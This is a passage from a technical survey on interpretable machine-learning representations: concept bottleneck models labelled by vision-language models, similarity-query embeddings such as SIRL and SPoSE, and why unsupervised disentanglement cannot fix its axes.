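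This is decent evidence about the strongest matches, but those are the images that training emphasised most. Ten images can't show how often a unit misses its concept, or what a moderately high value means. In one case, the model misclassified a strainer as a poke bonnet because its unit for "a hat" was active, and setting that unit to zero corrected the answer.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compares machine-made labels with human ones on three datasets. The machines used the same concept lists as the people, so any disagreement is in the labels, not in the choice of concepts. In the table, the first figure is precision, the share of the machine's labels that match the human ones, and the second is recall, the share of the human labels that the machine reproduces.

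| Labelling model | Simple 3D shapes | Celebrity faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32% / 30% | 58% / 65% | 53% / 58% |
| Grounding DINO | 18% / 64% | 56% / 54% | 97% / 90% |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 13% / 13% | 69% / 67% | 92% / 66% |

The results were worst for the shapes, whose concepts are mostly colours and basic forms that people can label easily. Debole and colleagues suspect that the computer-drawn images looked too different from the photographs the models had learned from. So a phrase that is clear to a person can still get an unreliable score.

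The good results for birds call for some caution too. The dataset assigns concepts to species, so a bird photographed from behind still counts as having a striped breast. Bogani and colleagues had to choose their sparrow photographs by hand to avoid such cases. A labelling model could match the human labels by recognising the species, without detecting the stripe.

These models are also small or old. Debole and colleagues expected larger ones to label better but did not test them because of the cost, so the percentages don't establish a limit on what current models can do. They do show that a designer has to measure label quality for each dataset.

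A model's final accuracy can't replace this measurement. In a later comparison by the same group, the label-free model scored 0.96 out of 1 at deciding whether a picture of 3D shapes contained a red pill, but only 0.57 for its concepts. These are F1 scores averaged over "present" and "absent", and always answering "absent" would score roughly 0.45 for the concepts. The model had evidently found the pill through values that did not mean what their names suggested. In the 2025 study, leakage was also much higher for this model than for one trained on human labels, at 0.64 versus 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the birds, though, the model trained on human labels leaked more.

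### Random strings as concepts

In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) replaced the concepts with random strings such as "yeoxs" and with terms from Roman law. The models still classified more than 85% of the images correctly on ImageNet100, a 100-class version of ImageNet.

The explanation is simple algebra. In the label-free model, one matrix, C, turns the network's image features into concept values, and another, A, turns those values into scores for the classes:

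**class scores = A · (C · features) = (A · C) · features**

Applying two matrices in a row is equivalent to applying a single matrix, so the model can compute the same answers as a classifier without concepts. As with the mixed robot in the coffee example, a linear layer can undo the mixing and recover the useful features. A short list of concepts would limit how much information passes through, but Tapli and colleagues used 2,500 random strings, which is too many to limit it much.

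They fix this by inserting a simple non-linear step into the part of the model that computes the concept values, so that the two matrices no longer merge into one. With this change, the choice of concepts affected accuracy, which fell by about 25 percentage points on ImageNet100 when random strings replaced the GPT-3 concepts.

But the model with sensible concepts got 85.5% right, so the one with random strings must still have got about 60%, compared with 1% for guessing. Most of the useful information still passed through the meaningless names. So a drop in accuracy with nonsense concepts doesn't prove that sensible concepts carry only the information their names describe, and Tapli and colleagues say their models still need testing for leakage.

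They also propose a check for designers to run before training. It uses the entropy of the 100 highest scores to measure whether each image matches a few concepts strongly or many concepts about equally. Entropy is highest, at 4.61, when all 100 scores are the same. On ImageNet100, the GPT-3 concepts had an entropy of 3.66 and the random strings 4.57. For the birds, however, the attributes people had chosen had an entropy of 4.31, not far below the 4.49 for Roman law. The check can expose an absurd list, but it could also make a good list look poor when the vision-language model has trouble recognising the concepts.

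### Two levels of concepts

A flat list mixes general features with specific ones. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) puts them in separate lists. For ImageNet, GPT-4 groups the 1,000 classes into 61 broader ones such as "dog" and lists features for each. One layer uses these general concepts to recognise a dog, and another uses more specific concepts to recognise a Tibetan mastiff. Training encourages the two layers to rely on the same part of the image and to give compatible answers.

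This model classified 75.5% of the ImageNet images correctly, compared with 72.0% for the label-free model. Enlarging the label-free model's concept list to the same total raised its accuracy only to 72.1%, so the improvement did not come just from having more concepts. Fifty people also rated explanations for 35 images on a scale from 1 to 5. On average, they gave the two-level model 3.39 and the label-free model 2.85 for how well the explanation helped them understand the classification, and 3.38 and 2.84 for the explanation's accuracy.

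Using two levels helps with concepts at the wrong level of abstraction, but it doesn't make the labels more reliable. CLIP still provides the target values for every concept, and the raters judged whether an explanation seemed accurate, so a plausible but wrong explanation could seem accurate to them. The levels also contradicted each other for about 16% of the ImageNet images, where the model's specific answer did not belong to the broad class it had chosen.

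### Adding a few hundred human labels

*Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) returns a small part of the labelling to people. The method keeps the vision-language model's image vectors but ignores its labels for individual concepts, because the model may be wrong about whether a bird has a striped breast and still give similar birds similar vectors.

People label the concepts in a small sample of images. For each concept, a *Gaussian process* then estimates the value for a new image from the labelled images nearby. How much one image affects another depends on the distance between their vectors a and b:

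**influence = α² · exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2ρ²)**

Here α sets the overall scale and ρ sets how quickly the influence fades with distance. At a distance of ρ, 61% of the influence remains, and at 3ρ only 1%. An image far from every labelled example gets an uncertain estimate, and the method uses this uncertainty to choose which concepts to ask about next.

Debole and colleagues started with 40 labelled images and added 60 at a time until they had 340, which was between 0.7% and 7% of the training data. The table gives F1 scores for the concepts. The first column shows the best of three models that had only machine-made labels, and the last shows an ordinary bottleneck model with human labels for the whole training set.

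| Dataset | Machine labels only | 340 images, ordinary model | 340 images, new method with CLIP | All images, ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D shapes | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Faces | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Skin lesions | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Birds | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

A few hundred labelled images thus made up much of the difference between machine-made and human labels, and on the skin lesions were enough to match the fully labelled model. The new method's confidence estimates were also much better than those of the other models, which matters when a user has to decide which concepts to double-check.

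With image vectors from another model, DINO, and the same number of labelled images, a plain linear classifier did about as well as the Gaussian process on faces and skin lesions. Human labels and good image vectors therefore seem to account for most of the gain.

The figure of 340 images may also understate the work. Labelling all 112 concepts in 340 bird photographs would take 38,080 judgements, which is several days of work for one person, even at three seconds each with no breaks.

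### Choosing what a robot attends to

A language model can also select which parts of a scene a robot may ignore, a simpler task than naming concepts for a classifier. Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) introduced this approach in *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*. A user describes the task in a sentence, and a language model selects the features of the scene that matter for it. The system hides the rest, and the robot learns from a few demonstrations in the reduced scene.

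With the coffee mug, the model would presumably keep the laptop and hide the desk lamp. The robot then couldn't learn to prefer a lit desk, no matter how often the lamp was on during the demonstrations. In simulated tasks, the model's selections resembled hand-designed ones and took a fraction of the time. They also made the robot's learning more robust to spurious correlations.

A task description often leaves out what a particular person cares about. "Bring me the coffee" doesn't mention the laptop, and someone with an old laptop may not mind the risk of a spill. In *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024) also use the person's behaviour. If she moves the mug straight across the table one day and around the laptop another day, the language model suggests preferences that could explain the difference. It then selects features that fit the most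 likely preference or, if it is too uncertain, asks her. The researchers tested the method in simulation, in a user study and on a Spot robot.

The method works only if her behavior changes in a way that reveals the preference and the language model proposes the right explanation. If the model doesn't, the robot could lose access to something she cares about, and no choice of reward can make up for that. Leaving an irrelevant feature in the scene is less harmful, because the robot can still learn from more demonstrations that the feature doesn't matter.

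### Concept labels for an agent that is still learning

A classifier's training images exist before anyone labels them, but an agent that learns by *reinforcement learning* (trial and error with a reward) produces its own data, which changes as it improves. Suppose the agent has to find a key and open a door. At first it almost never opens the door, so labels collected then contain hardly any examples of "door open". Labelling every situation throughout training would solve this, but could take millions of labels.

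*LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2025) alternates between learning concepts and learning how to act. In each round, the agent acts with its current policy and stores only a random sample of the situations it encounters, because consecutive frames are nearly identical. A person then labels the stored situations on which several concept predictors disagree most. The concept part of the network learns from these labels, then stays fixed while the agent learns to act using the predicted concepts.

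The method needed at most 500 concept labels in three simple environments and at most 5,000 in two more complex ones, without any loss in performance. The researchers also tried a vision-language model as the labeller, and it worked well in some environments and less well in others. Wrong labels can influence what an agent does and therefore which situations it sees next.

### Who decides what the words mean

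In a hand-labelled model, people decide which birds count as having "a red head", but in a label-free model that depends on how CLIP relates images to text. The user can read the phrase, but she didn't choose it and hasn't been asked whether the score fits what she means by it. This may not matter much for a red head. But participants in *Agile Deliberation* needed 45 minutes to work out their own views on "healthy food", and a general model can at best supply an average meaning for it.

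One reply is that a person can check a proposed list faster than she could write one. The psychiatrist's quick decisions about proposed variables give this some indirect support. So does the check of all 4,505 ImageNet concepts, which took 13,515 ratings but cost about $676 in pay, at 5 cents per rating. But none of these studies compared how long people take to check a list with how long they take to write one, so the claim is plausible but not established.

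Quick checks can miss problems, as with the psychiatrist's definition of "overweight", and reading a list of concepts doesn't show which ones are missing. Oikarinen and colleagues found that some errors came from missing concepts, for example when two species of snake differ in a fine pattern that is hard to describe.

Checking the scores is harder than checking the words because people have to compare the scores with images. Participants in the studies by Bogani and colleagues had just six concepts on the screen and still left most of the wrong ones uncorrected.

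Having a language model make the corrections as well does not reliably improve accuracy. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tested this on a synthetic task about robots. In one setting, a bottleneck model was right 84.5% of the time without corrections. Correcting at most one concept per case raised this to 91.8% with perfect corrections and 88.6% with a simulated expert's, but a language model's corrections lowered it slightly, to 83.9%. In another setting, the language model's corrections raised accuracy from 77.6% to 80.5%.

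The user could check the model's labels more reliably by labeling a random sample of images herself and comparing the results. With 340 images, she could estimate the rate of agreement on a concept to within about 5 percentage points. But if the concept appears in only 5% of images, she would have just about 17 examples for testing whether the model detects it when it is present.

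## Learning a whole embedding from similarity questions

Unlike the methods so far, similarity queries don't need a teacher, labeller or language model to single out each concept. In *SIRL* (Similarity-based Implicit Representation Learning), Bobu and colleagues show a person three paths of a robot arm and ask which two are most alike. She might pick two that carry the mug low and well clear of the laptop, even though one passes it on the left and the other on the right. A network trained on many such answers learns an embedding in which similar paths lie close together.

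The question involves three paths because a person asked whether two paths are similar would have to decide how similar is similar enough. Like feature traces, the method relies on people being better at comparing things than at measuring them.

### One query in numbers

Suppose the person cares about the mug's height above the table and its distance from the laptop, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

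| Path | Route | Height | Distance from laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Round the left side of the laptop | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| B | Round the right side of the laptop | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| C | Much like A, but over the edge of the laptop | 0.2 | 0.1 |

In their simulations, Bobu and colleagues assume that a person picks the pair with the smallest squared distance between their features. This distance is 0.02 for A and B, 0.65 for A and C, and 0.49 for B and C, so the person answers "A and B".

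The robot receives the answer but not the features. Its network φ turns each path into a short vector, and d(A,B) is the squared distance between the vectors for A and B. Training lowers a *triplet loss*:

**loss = max(d(A,B) − d(A,C) + α, 0) + max(d(A,B) − d(B,C) + α, 0)**

The loss is zero when A and B are closer to each other than either is to C, by a margin of at least α. Without the margin, the network could get zero loss by mapping every path to the same point. With α set to 1, this mapping gives a loss of 2 per query.

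An untrained network will probably place A near C, because the arm's joints move in almost the same way in both. Suppose it puts A at (0, 0), B at (2, 1) and C at (1, 0). Real training changes the network's weights, but this example moves the three points directly to show the effect. Each step moves every point in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, by 0.1 times the slope.

| | d(A,B) | d(A,C) | d(B,C) | Loss |
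|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 9.00 |
| After one step | 0.80 | 0.52 | 1.16 | 1.92 |
| After two steps | 0.13 | 1.47 | 1.88 | 0 |

Since the same network embeds every path, a change that brings A and B together also moves paths that nobody has judged. With enough varied queries, the network should learn that passing left or right of the laptop makes no difference and passing over it does.

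### What an answer contains

Two paths seem alike to the person only if they match in every feature she cares about. The network therefore has to store every feature that affects her answers, and it learns them all from the same data. She never has to name a feature, and may not know she is using it.

Her answer also doesn't reveal which path she prefers. Someone who wants the mug far from the laptop and someone who wants an espresso right beside it could both answer "A and B". If the robot asked which path she preferred, it would learn about one task, and her answers wouldn't reflect features that don't matter in that task. Similarity answers are about the representation instead, so several people with different preferences can split the questions.

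Each answer provides little information. A choice among three options provides at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, so a thousand answers provide at most 1,585 bits. A choice between two paths provides at most 1 bit, but the person has only two paths to watch.

### Tests with simulated people

Bobu and colleagues tested the method in two simulated environments. In the simpler one, a robot crosses a five-by-five grid containing a laptop and two obstacles. Each path is a list of 19 numbers, and the four features that matter are the distances to the three objects and the angle of the robot's cup. The other environment has a seven-joint arm at a table with a person and a laptop. Each path there is a list of 2,037 numbers, and the features are height above the table, tilt, distance to the laptop and personal space. The embedding had six dimensions in both environments.

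They compared it with four alternatives:

- A *variational autoencoder* compresses each path and learns to reconstruct it, without any human input.
- *Multi-task preferences* come from 10 or 50 simulated people with different rewards, who say which of two paths they prefer. Their reward networks share their first layers, which become the embedding.
- *Single preference* uses the same kind of question but asks one ideal person who gives all features equal weight.
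- A *random* network has no training. It can't learn anything useful, but it can't learn a spurious correlation either.

All the methods that used human answers received the same number of them, from 100 to 1,000.

To measure the quality of an embedding, the researchers froze it and fitted a linear map from its six numbers to the four true features, using 80% of a set of labelled paths. The squared error on the other 20% is the *feature prediction error*. It closely resembles the error term in the alignment score.

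With enough queries, similarity training gave the lowest error in both environments. On the grid, preferences from 50 people produced a worse embedding than the random network, while preferences from 10 people did better. With 1,000 questions, each of the 50 people answers only 20, which is very little data for learning a reward. Asking fewer people gives more data on each reward but covers fewer rewards, and similarity queries avoid this trade-off.

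The researchers then used each embedding to learn 20 new rewards, with between 10 and 190 preference questions for each, and measured how often the learned reward predicted the preferred path in new pairs. After 1,000 similarity queries, SIRL was more accurate than every alternative in both environments. But after only 100 similarity queries, its embedding for the arm did no better than a random one.

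The autoencoder did badly on the arm because it has to reconstruct all 2,037 numbers, and the four features make up a tiny part of what those numbers describe. Starting SIRL from the autoencoder improved results on the grid but worsened them on the arm. A random network often did better than one trained on preferences, which suggests that a representation biased towards the wrong features can be worse than an arbitrary one.

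These simulations are favourable to SIRL because the simulated people never made a mistake and judged similarity by squared distance, exactly as the loss assumes. The results show that the method can find the right features when people answer this way, so the user study is the more important test.

### Ten real people

Ten people aged 20 to 28, most with a technical background, each answered 100 similarity queries about the simulated arm. The researchers reduced the features to two, height above the table and distance to the laptop, explained both to the participants before the queries, and trained one embedding on all 1,000 answers. Each participant then received a scenario, such as smoke in the kitchen that made it safer to keep the arm high, and answered 100 preference questions about it.

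The researchers compared the SIRL embedding with a random network, which had been the best realistic alternative in the simulations. The SIRL embedding was about twice as good at predicting the two features (p < 0.0001) and also led to better predictions of people's preferences (p = 0.025). When the researchers left out one participant's similarity answers and tested the embedding on that person's preferences, the advantage was almost the same (p = 0.043). This suggests that a new user could benefit from other people's answers.

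However, the effect was much smaller than in simulation. Participants watched three-dimensional movements on a flat screen, and some found that the viewpoint changed how similar the paths looked. Some also struggled to choose when the two features pointed to different answers. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that by explaining the features they had "almost 'engineered'" the participants' representation. The study therefore can't show whether similarity queries would uncover features that nobody had mentioned, which is the main reason for using them.

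### When similarity depends on something else

The participants' difficulty in choosing comes from the question itself. Suppose the first path is low and far from the laptop, the second is low and near it, and the third is high and near it. The second path matches the first in height and the third in distance from the laptop. Which pair a participant picks as most similar depends on how much each feature matters to her at the moment, so smoke in the kitchen could change her answer. Her answers do contain some information about her preferences after all, and a feature she currently gives little weight may hardly appear in the embedding.

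Rare features pose a similar problem. If one path in 50 passes close to a burning candle, only about 6 of every 100 random queries will include such a path. Even then, the candle affects the answer only if the three paths are fairly well matched in other ways. A person who teaches by feature traces can instead choose to teach the candle. Bobu and colleagues suggest using the current embedding to choose queries, so that later ones focus on particular features, but they did not test this.

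Answering hundreds of questions also takes time that people might rather use to get the robot to do what they want. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) replaced the questions with the choices people already make when exploring a robot's options. They asked 25 participants to design signals for a small wheeled robot, such as a sound or head movement to show that it had found a lost item. Participants browsed up to a hundred options at a time and tried out the ones that interested them. The researchers then formed triplets from two options a person had tried and one they had ignored, or one tried and two ignored, and trained an embedding with the same symmetric loss as SIRL.

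Each participant tried about 73 options, spending an average of 9 seconds on each. When the robot instead asked them to choose a favourite among three options, an answer took 27 seconds. If similarity queries took as long, 100 of them would take 45 minutes.

The researchers tested the embeddings on rankings by 42 other people. They compared seven ways of learning an embedding, three of which used the browsing data, for each combination of five embedding sizes and three types of signal. A browsing-based method learned people's preferences best in 13 of the 15 comparisons, though it was not always the same one. For predicting choices about head movements with a more flexible reward model, a random network did equally well.

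Browsing takes little effort, but it mixes similarity with interest. Two sounds can interest someone for quite different reasons, and the loss will still pull them together. Dennler and colleagues did not compare their method with similarity queries, so it is unclear how much information about the features browsing loses.

### Rotating an embedding

Even unlimited, perfectly consistent answers would leave a further problem. Imagine an embedding whose first dimension is height and whose second is distance from the laptop, in some convenient unit. We can rotate it by about 37 degrees:

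**new first = 0.8 × height + 0.6 × distance**

**new second = −0.6 × height + 0.8 × distance**

| Path | Before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| P | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Q | (5, 0) | (4, −3) |
| R | (0, 10) | (6, 8) |

The squared distance between P and Q is 25 before the rotation and 16 + 9 = 25 after it. It stays at 100 for P and R, and at 125 for Q and R. Any rotation preserves the distances between any set of points, so every possible query has the same loss in both embeddings, and more answers can't determine which one the network learns.

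But only the original embedding is disentangled. Q differs from P only in height, but after the rotation they differ in both dimensions. An embedding with six dimensions can rotate in 15 independent ways, so training is very unlikely to end up with one feature per dimension. Unlabelled data leave a related ambiguity, with or without distances.

A linear map can undo the rotation, as with the mixed robot in the coffee example, so SIRL can succeed on both of its measures even if its embedding is entangled. In the user study, the learned embedding helped slightly more with preferences that involved both features, which Bobu and colleagues take as a hint that it had entangled the two.

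### Finding readable dimensions of objects

Psychologists have turned similarity judgements into spatial maps since the 1960s, and more recently they have found ways to choose the axes. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) introduced Sparse Positive Similarity Embedding (SPoSE), which gives each object a list of numbers that can't be negative. Each number should measure how strongly some aspect, such as being an animal, is present in the object. The similarity of two objects is the dot product of their lists, and a softmax turns the three similarities in a question into probabilities:

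**P(choose i and j) = e^S(i,j) / (e^S(i,j) + e^S(i,k) + e^S(j,k))**

If the similarities are 2, 1 and 0, the model predicts that people will choose the corresponding pairs 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. Unlike the simulated people in the robot experiments, this model allows for inconsistent answers. As *VICE* (2022) sets it out, training looks for the lists that make the observed answers most probable, minus a penalty on their size:

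**minimise −log P(all answers) + λ × sum of all the numbers, with no number below zero**

A rotation leaves dot products unchanged, so the answers alone still can't determine the axes, but the other two parts of the objective can. In the example above, the rotation gives Q a negative number, which the method doesn't allow. Without that rule, the penalty would still favour the original axes, because the sizes of the numbers add up to 15 before the rotation and 21 after it.

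This works if people's own dimensions are sparse, meaning that most objects have a value of zero on most of them. "Animal" fits this description well, but height above the table does not, because nearly every robot path has some height. If high paths also tended to stay far from the laptop, the penalty could favour the wrong axes. A path with a height of 8 and a distance of 6 adds 14 to the sum on the original axes, but only 10 after the rotation, which puts it at (10, 0). SPoSE might then find a single dimension for "high and far".

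Something like this happened with real objects. In *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) collected 4.70 million answers from 12,340 people about pictures of 1,854 objects. An earlier embedding based on 1.46 million answers had 49 interpretable dimensions. The embedding based on the larger dataset had 66, and some of the new ones came from splitting dimensions that had mixed two aspects, such as "plant-related" and "green". Since most plants are green, it presumably takes many comparisons to separate the two.

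The result also depends somewhat on the random starting point. Hebart and colleagues trained 72 models and kept the one whose dimensions were most reproducible. After training, someone still has to name each dimension by looking at the objects that score highest on it.

Several million answers is a small fraction of the 1.06 billion needed to ask about every possible triplet of these objects, though it may still be a lot for robotics. SPoSE also has to learn a separate list for each object, whereas SIRL's network can place a new path from its coordinates. The approach works for moving scenes too. *Revealing Key Dimensions Underlying the Recognition of Dynamic Human Actions* applied it to 768 short videos, using 1.25 million choices from 6,036 people. *Core dimensions of human material perception* found 36 interpretable dimensions of how materials look, using over 1.8 million judgements about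 600 photographs.

A simpler method can do almost as well as SPoSE. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) first combines the answers into one table of pairwise similarities and then breaks the table down into dimensions. The method predicted 63.97% of new answers correctly, compared with 64.12% for SPoSE and 33% for guessing.

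### How much people agree

Accuracy of about 64% is close to the limit for one embedding shared by everybody. To estimate that limit, researchers had 30 people judge the same 1,000 triplets and checked how often one person's answer matched the majority of the others. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) reports that it matched 67.8% of the time. If the remaining answers are split evenly between the other two options, one person's answer gives only about 0.36 bits of information about what most people would choose, out of a maximum of 1.6.

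People agree with themselves more often than they agree with each other. When people saw a triplet again, they gave the same answer 86% of the time. This probably overestimates their consistency, because the repeat came only 16 to 20 questions later and they may have remembered their choice. Still, the gap suggests that much of the disagreement between people reflects real differences in how they see the objects. An embedding built from everyone's answers will average these differences away, which matters for a robot that serves one household.

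Those differences could also help determine the axes. In the rotation example, suppose another person cares about the same two features but counts differences in height double. For her, the squared distance from P to Q is 100 instead of 25, while P and R remain 100 apart. The original embedding can reproduce this by stretching its first dimension. The rotated one can't reproduce it by stretching its dimensions, because one of the weights would have to be negative. So if people share the same features and differ only in their weights, comparing their answers can rule out rotations that one person's answers alone can't.

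The survey of representational alignment by Muttenthaler and colleagues mentions INDSCAL, a technique from the 1970s for studying such individual differences. SIRL discards these differences by pooling all the answers. Separating the answers by person, or by context for the same person, might make its embeddings easier to read, though people may differ in which features they use as well as in how they weight them.

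### Adjusting vision models to human judgements

Large vision models already have embeddings, so researchers can use similarity judgements to adjust one instead of building it from scratch. The most extensive attempt is AligNet, described in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025). Ordinary models distinguish dog breeds well but often miss broader relationships. One classifier placed lizards near plants and fruit, apparently because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

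The method makes a limited amount of human data go further, much as the bootstrapping method did for the robot's single concepts:

1. The researchers fit a linear adjustment to the embedding of one large model, the teacher, so that its similarities match people's answers about the THINGS objects. They also train it to be uncertain where people are.
2. They group the images of ImageNet by their positions in the adjusted embedding and form new triplets, with two images from one group and one from another.
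3. The teacher estimates the probability of each possible answer to these triplets.
4. Other vision models learn to reproduce those probabilities, with a penalty for moving too far from their original weights.

The teacher matched 61.7% of people's answers on the original task. To test the other models, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new judgements from 473 people. On triplets from broadly different categories, the models matched people's majority answers 36% to 57% of the time before the adjustment and 66% to 69% after it. An individual person matched the majority of the others 62% of the time, so the adjusted models predicted the typical answer better than one person does. For fine distinctions within a category, the models improved to 59% to 63%, slightly below the human figure of 66%.

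The adjusted models were also more useful for other tasks. When they learned new image categories from a single example each, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. On photographs chosen because they mislead vision models, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. But a closer match with people doesn't guarantee such gains. The alignment survey cites a 2023 study in which models with medium alignment needed more examples than highly aligned or highly misaligned models.

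AligNet improves distances between images, but its dimensions still have no names. It also treats the similarity of two images as fixed. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) lets similarity change with context. One of its triplets shows a dog, a horse-drawn cart, and a canoe. A model without context picks the dog as the odd one out because the other two show vehicles. With a picture of a deer as context, people pick the canoe.

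In their model, the context image c determines a matrix B, which stretches some directions of the embedding and shrinks others before the comparison:

**similarity of x and y in context c = (B·x) · (B·y)**

Born and colleagues trained it on about a million triplets. With three networks already trained with AligNet, a fixed adjustment predicted 59% to 60% of the answers, and the context-dependent one predicted 67% to 69%. Some of this gain may come from how they built the triplets. The original participants had chosen the two images most similar to the context image, and Born and colleagues assumed that those two were also the most similar to each other. A model that can use the context image therefore has a direct clue to the answer. They list this assumption as a limitation.

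The context matrix can stretch the embedding in any direction, but Born and colleagues note that human attention seems to work along fixed dimensions. If a model had to stretch the same few axes in every context, changes in people's answers from one context to another could reveal those axes, just as differences between people could. The model would probably fit the answers a little less well, but people would be more likely to understand its dimensions.

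## Learning factors without human labels and naming them afterwards

Similarity questions don't require anyone to name the features, but they still need human answers, sometimes millions of them. It would take less human work to let a network search unlabelled data for the underlying factors and have people name its dimensions after training. Each dimension would then need one name instead of hundreds of labels, provided it matches something a person can recognise.

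### The β-variational autoencoder

An *autoencoder* has an encoder, which compresses each input to a short list of numbers, and a decoder, which rebuilds the input from that list. In a *variational autoencoder* (VAE), the encoder produces a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each dimension, or position in the list. For each dimension, the decoder receives a random value from the normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation, so it has to rebuild the input from slightly noisy numbers.

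Higgins and colleagues introduced the β-VAE in 2017. Training maximises the following objective, which Sinha, Xiong and Zhang (2024) also use in *CoLiDR*:

**objective = reconstruction − β × (penalty for dimension 1 + penalty for dimension 2 + …)**

The reconstruction term is the average log-probability of the original input under the decoder. The penalty measures how far the encoder's distribution for a dimension is from a standard normal distribution, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

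**penalty = ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)**

A dimension that does not depend on the input can keep μ at 0 and σ at 1 for every picture, so its penalty is zero. If a dimension records the height of a mug with μ at 2 and σ at 0.5, its penalty is 2.3. In an ordinary VAE, β is 1, so recording the height this precisely is worthwhile only if it improves the reconstruction term by more than 2.3. With β at 4, the improvement has to exceed 9.3.

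Researchers had two reasons to expect that a larger β would separate the factors. First, a strong penalty limits how much the encoder can record, so the encoder should concentrate on the few factors that matter most for rebuilding the picture. One variant, AnnealedVAE, relaxes the limit gradually so that the encoder can learn one factor at a time. Second, the penalty pulls the dimensions towards a distribution in which they are independent. If the real factors also vary independently, the dimensions might correspond to them. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE directly penalise statistical dependence between dimensions.

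### A measure of disentanglement

The *mutual information gap* (MIG) is a common way to measure disentanglement. For each true factor, it compares the dimension that reveals most about the factor with the runner-up:

**gap = (I(best dimension; factor) − I(second-best dimension; factor)) / H(factor)**

As in the leakage score, I is mutual information and H is the total uncertainty about the factor. The MIG is the average gap over all factors.

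This measure distinguishes two robots in the coffee example with the same alignment score. In the robot with separate features for distance and tilt, one dimension carries one bit of information about distance, which is all there is, and the other carries none, so the gap is 1. In the mixed robot, the sum and the difference each carry half a bit about distance, so the gap is 0.

The MIG can miss a different kind of entanglement, in which a single dimension mixes two concepts. If one dimension held 2 × distance + tilt and the other held only noise, the first would reveal both factors completely, so both gaps would be 1. Another measure, Modularity, would detect this mixing because it tests whether each dimension depends on at most one factor. Both measures require the true factor values, so nobody can compute them for data without labels.

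### Why unlabelled data can't determine the axes

Suppose a set of pictures differs only in the mug's height, h, and its distance from the laptop, d, and that both are independent standard normal variables in suitable units. Rotating these axes by 45 degrees gives two new variables:

**u = (h − d)/√2, v = (h + d)/√2**

Each has a variance of ½ + ½ = 1, and their covariance is ½ − ½ = 0. Jointly normal variables with no covariance are independent, so u and v are again independent standard normal variables. A decoder that draws pictures from h and d needs only one extra step to draw them from u and v:

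**h = (u + v)/√2, d = (v − u)/√2**

Both models produce the same pictures with the same probabilities. If someone raises the mug by 1 and keeps its distance fixed, h rises by 1 and d stays the same, while u and v both rise by 0.71. The original model is therefore disentangled and the rotated one is entangled, but no number of pictures can show which is which. Similarity embeddings have the same problem with rotation, even though they learn from human answers.

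Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a general version of this result in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Their theorem applies to two or more independent factors that have a joint probability density. Infinitely many reversible transformations leave the distribution of these factors unchanged but make every new factor depend on every old one almost everywhere. A learner that has only the observations can't distinguish the original factors from the transformed ones. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that this remains true with infinite data.

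The factors don't have to be normal. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a plain rotation would be detectable, because it would turn the square of possible values into a diamond. Converting each factor to a standard normal variable, rotating, and converting back avoids this. The point (0.50, 0.50) stays where it is, while (0.84, 0.50) moves to (0.76, 0.76). A change in the first factor alone has become a change in both, and the values still fill the square evenly.

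The theorem covers only independent factors, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. It also allows any process for turning factors into observations, whereas real processes have structure that a method might exploit. A successful method therefore needs an *inductive bias* suited to the data, meaning a built-in preference for some solutions over others.

The β-VAE does have such a preference. Its encoder adds independent noise to each dimension. If the decoder needs height more precisely than distance, the ideal noise is small for height and large for distance. After the rotation, the same noise would be correlated between u and v, which this encoder can't produce. The objective can therefore favour the original axes. But this depends on how much each factor changes the pixels, which may have little to do with what a person would name.

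### Twelve thousand models

To test how well these preferences work, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models. They combined six methods with six penalty strengths, 50 random starting points and seven sets of simple images, such as drawn shapes and cars, whose factors were known. They measured disentanglement in six ways.

The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random starting point. A lucky run with a poor setting often beat an unlucky run with a good one. No method was consistently best.

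Someone without labels could train a well-disentangled model and still be unable to pick it out from the other runs. Quantities that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error, did not reliably indicate which models were disentangled. Choosing settings on one dataset and using them on another didn't help much either. The chosen settings did at least as well as a random model 80.7% of the time on the same dataset and measure, but only 59.3% on a different dataset.

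The researchers also tested whether disentangled models need fewer labelled examples to learn later tasks. They compared each model's accuracy after 100 labelled examples with its accuracy after 10,000, and found no reliable advantage for the more disentangled ones. They urge caution about this result because few of their models were well disentangled. They didn't test whether people find disentangled models easier to understand.

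### How a little extra information helps

Locatello and colleagues suggest several solutions, including using information about which observations belong together, interaction with the environment, and the order of events in time. The example of the rotated mug shows why such information helps.

Suppose the network is trained on pairs of pictures known to differ in only one factor. When the mug rises by 1, one number changes on the original axes, but two change after the 45-degree rotation. Requiring a single number to change rules out every rotation except those by multiples of 90 degrees, which only swap or reverse the axes. Nobody has to label which factor changed, but someone still has to name the dimensions afterwards.

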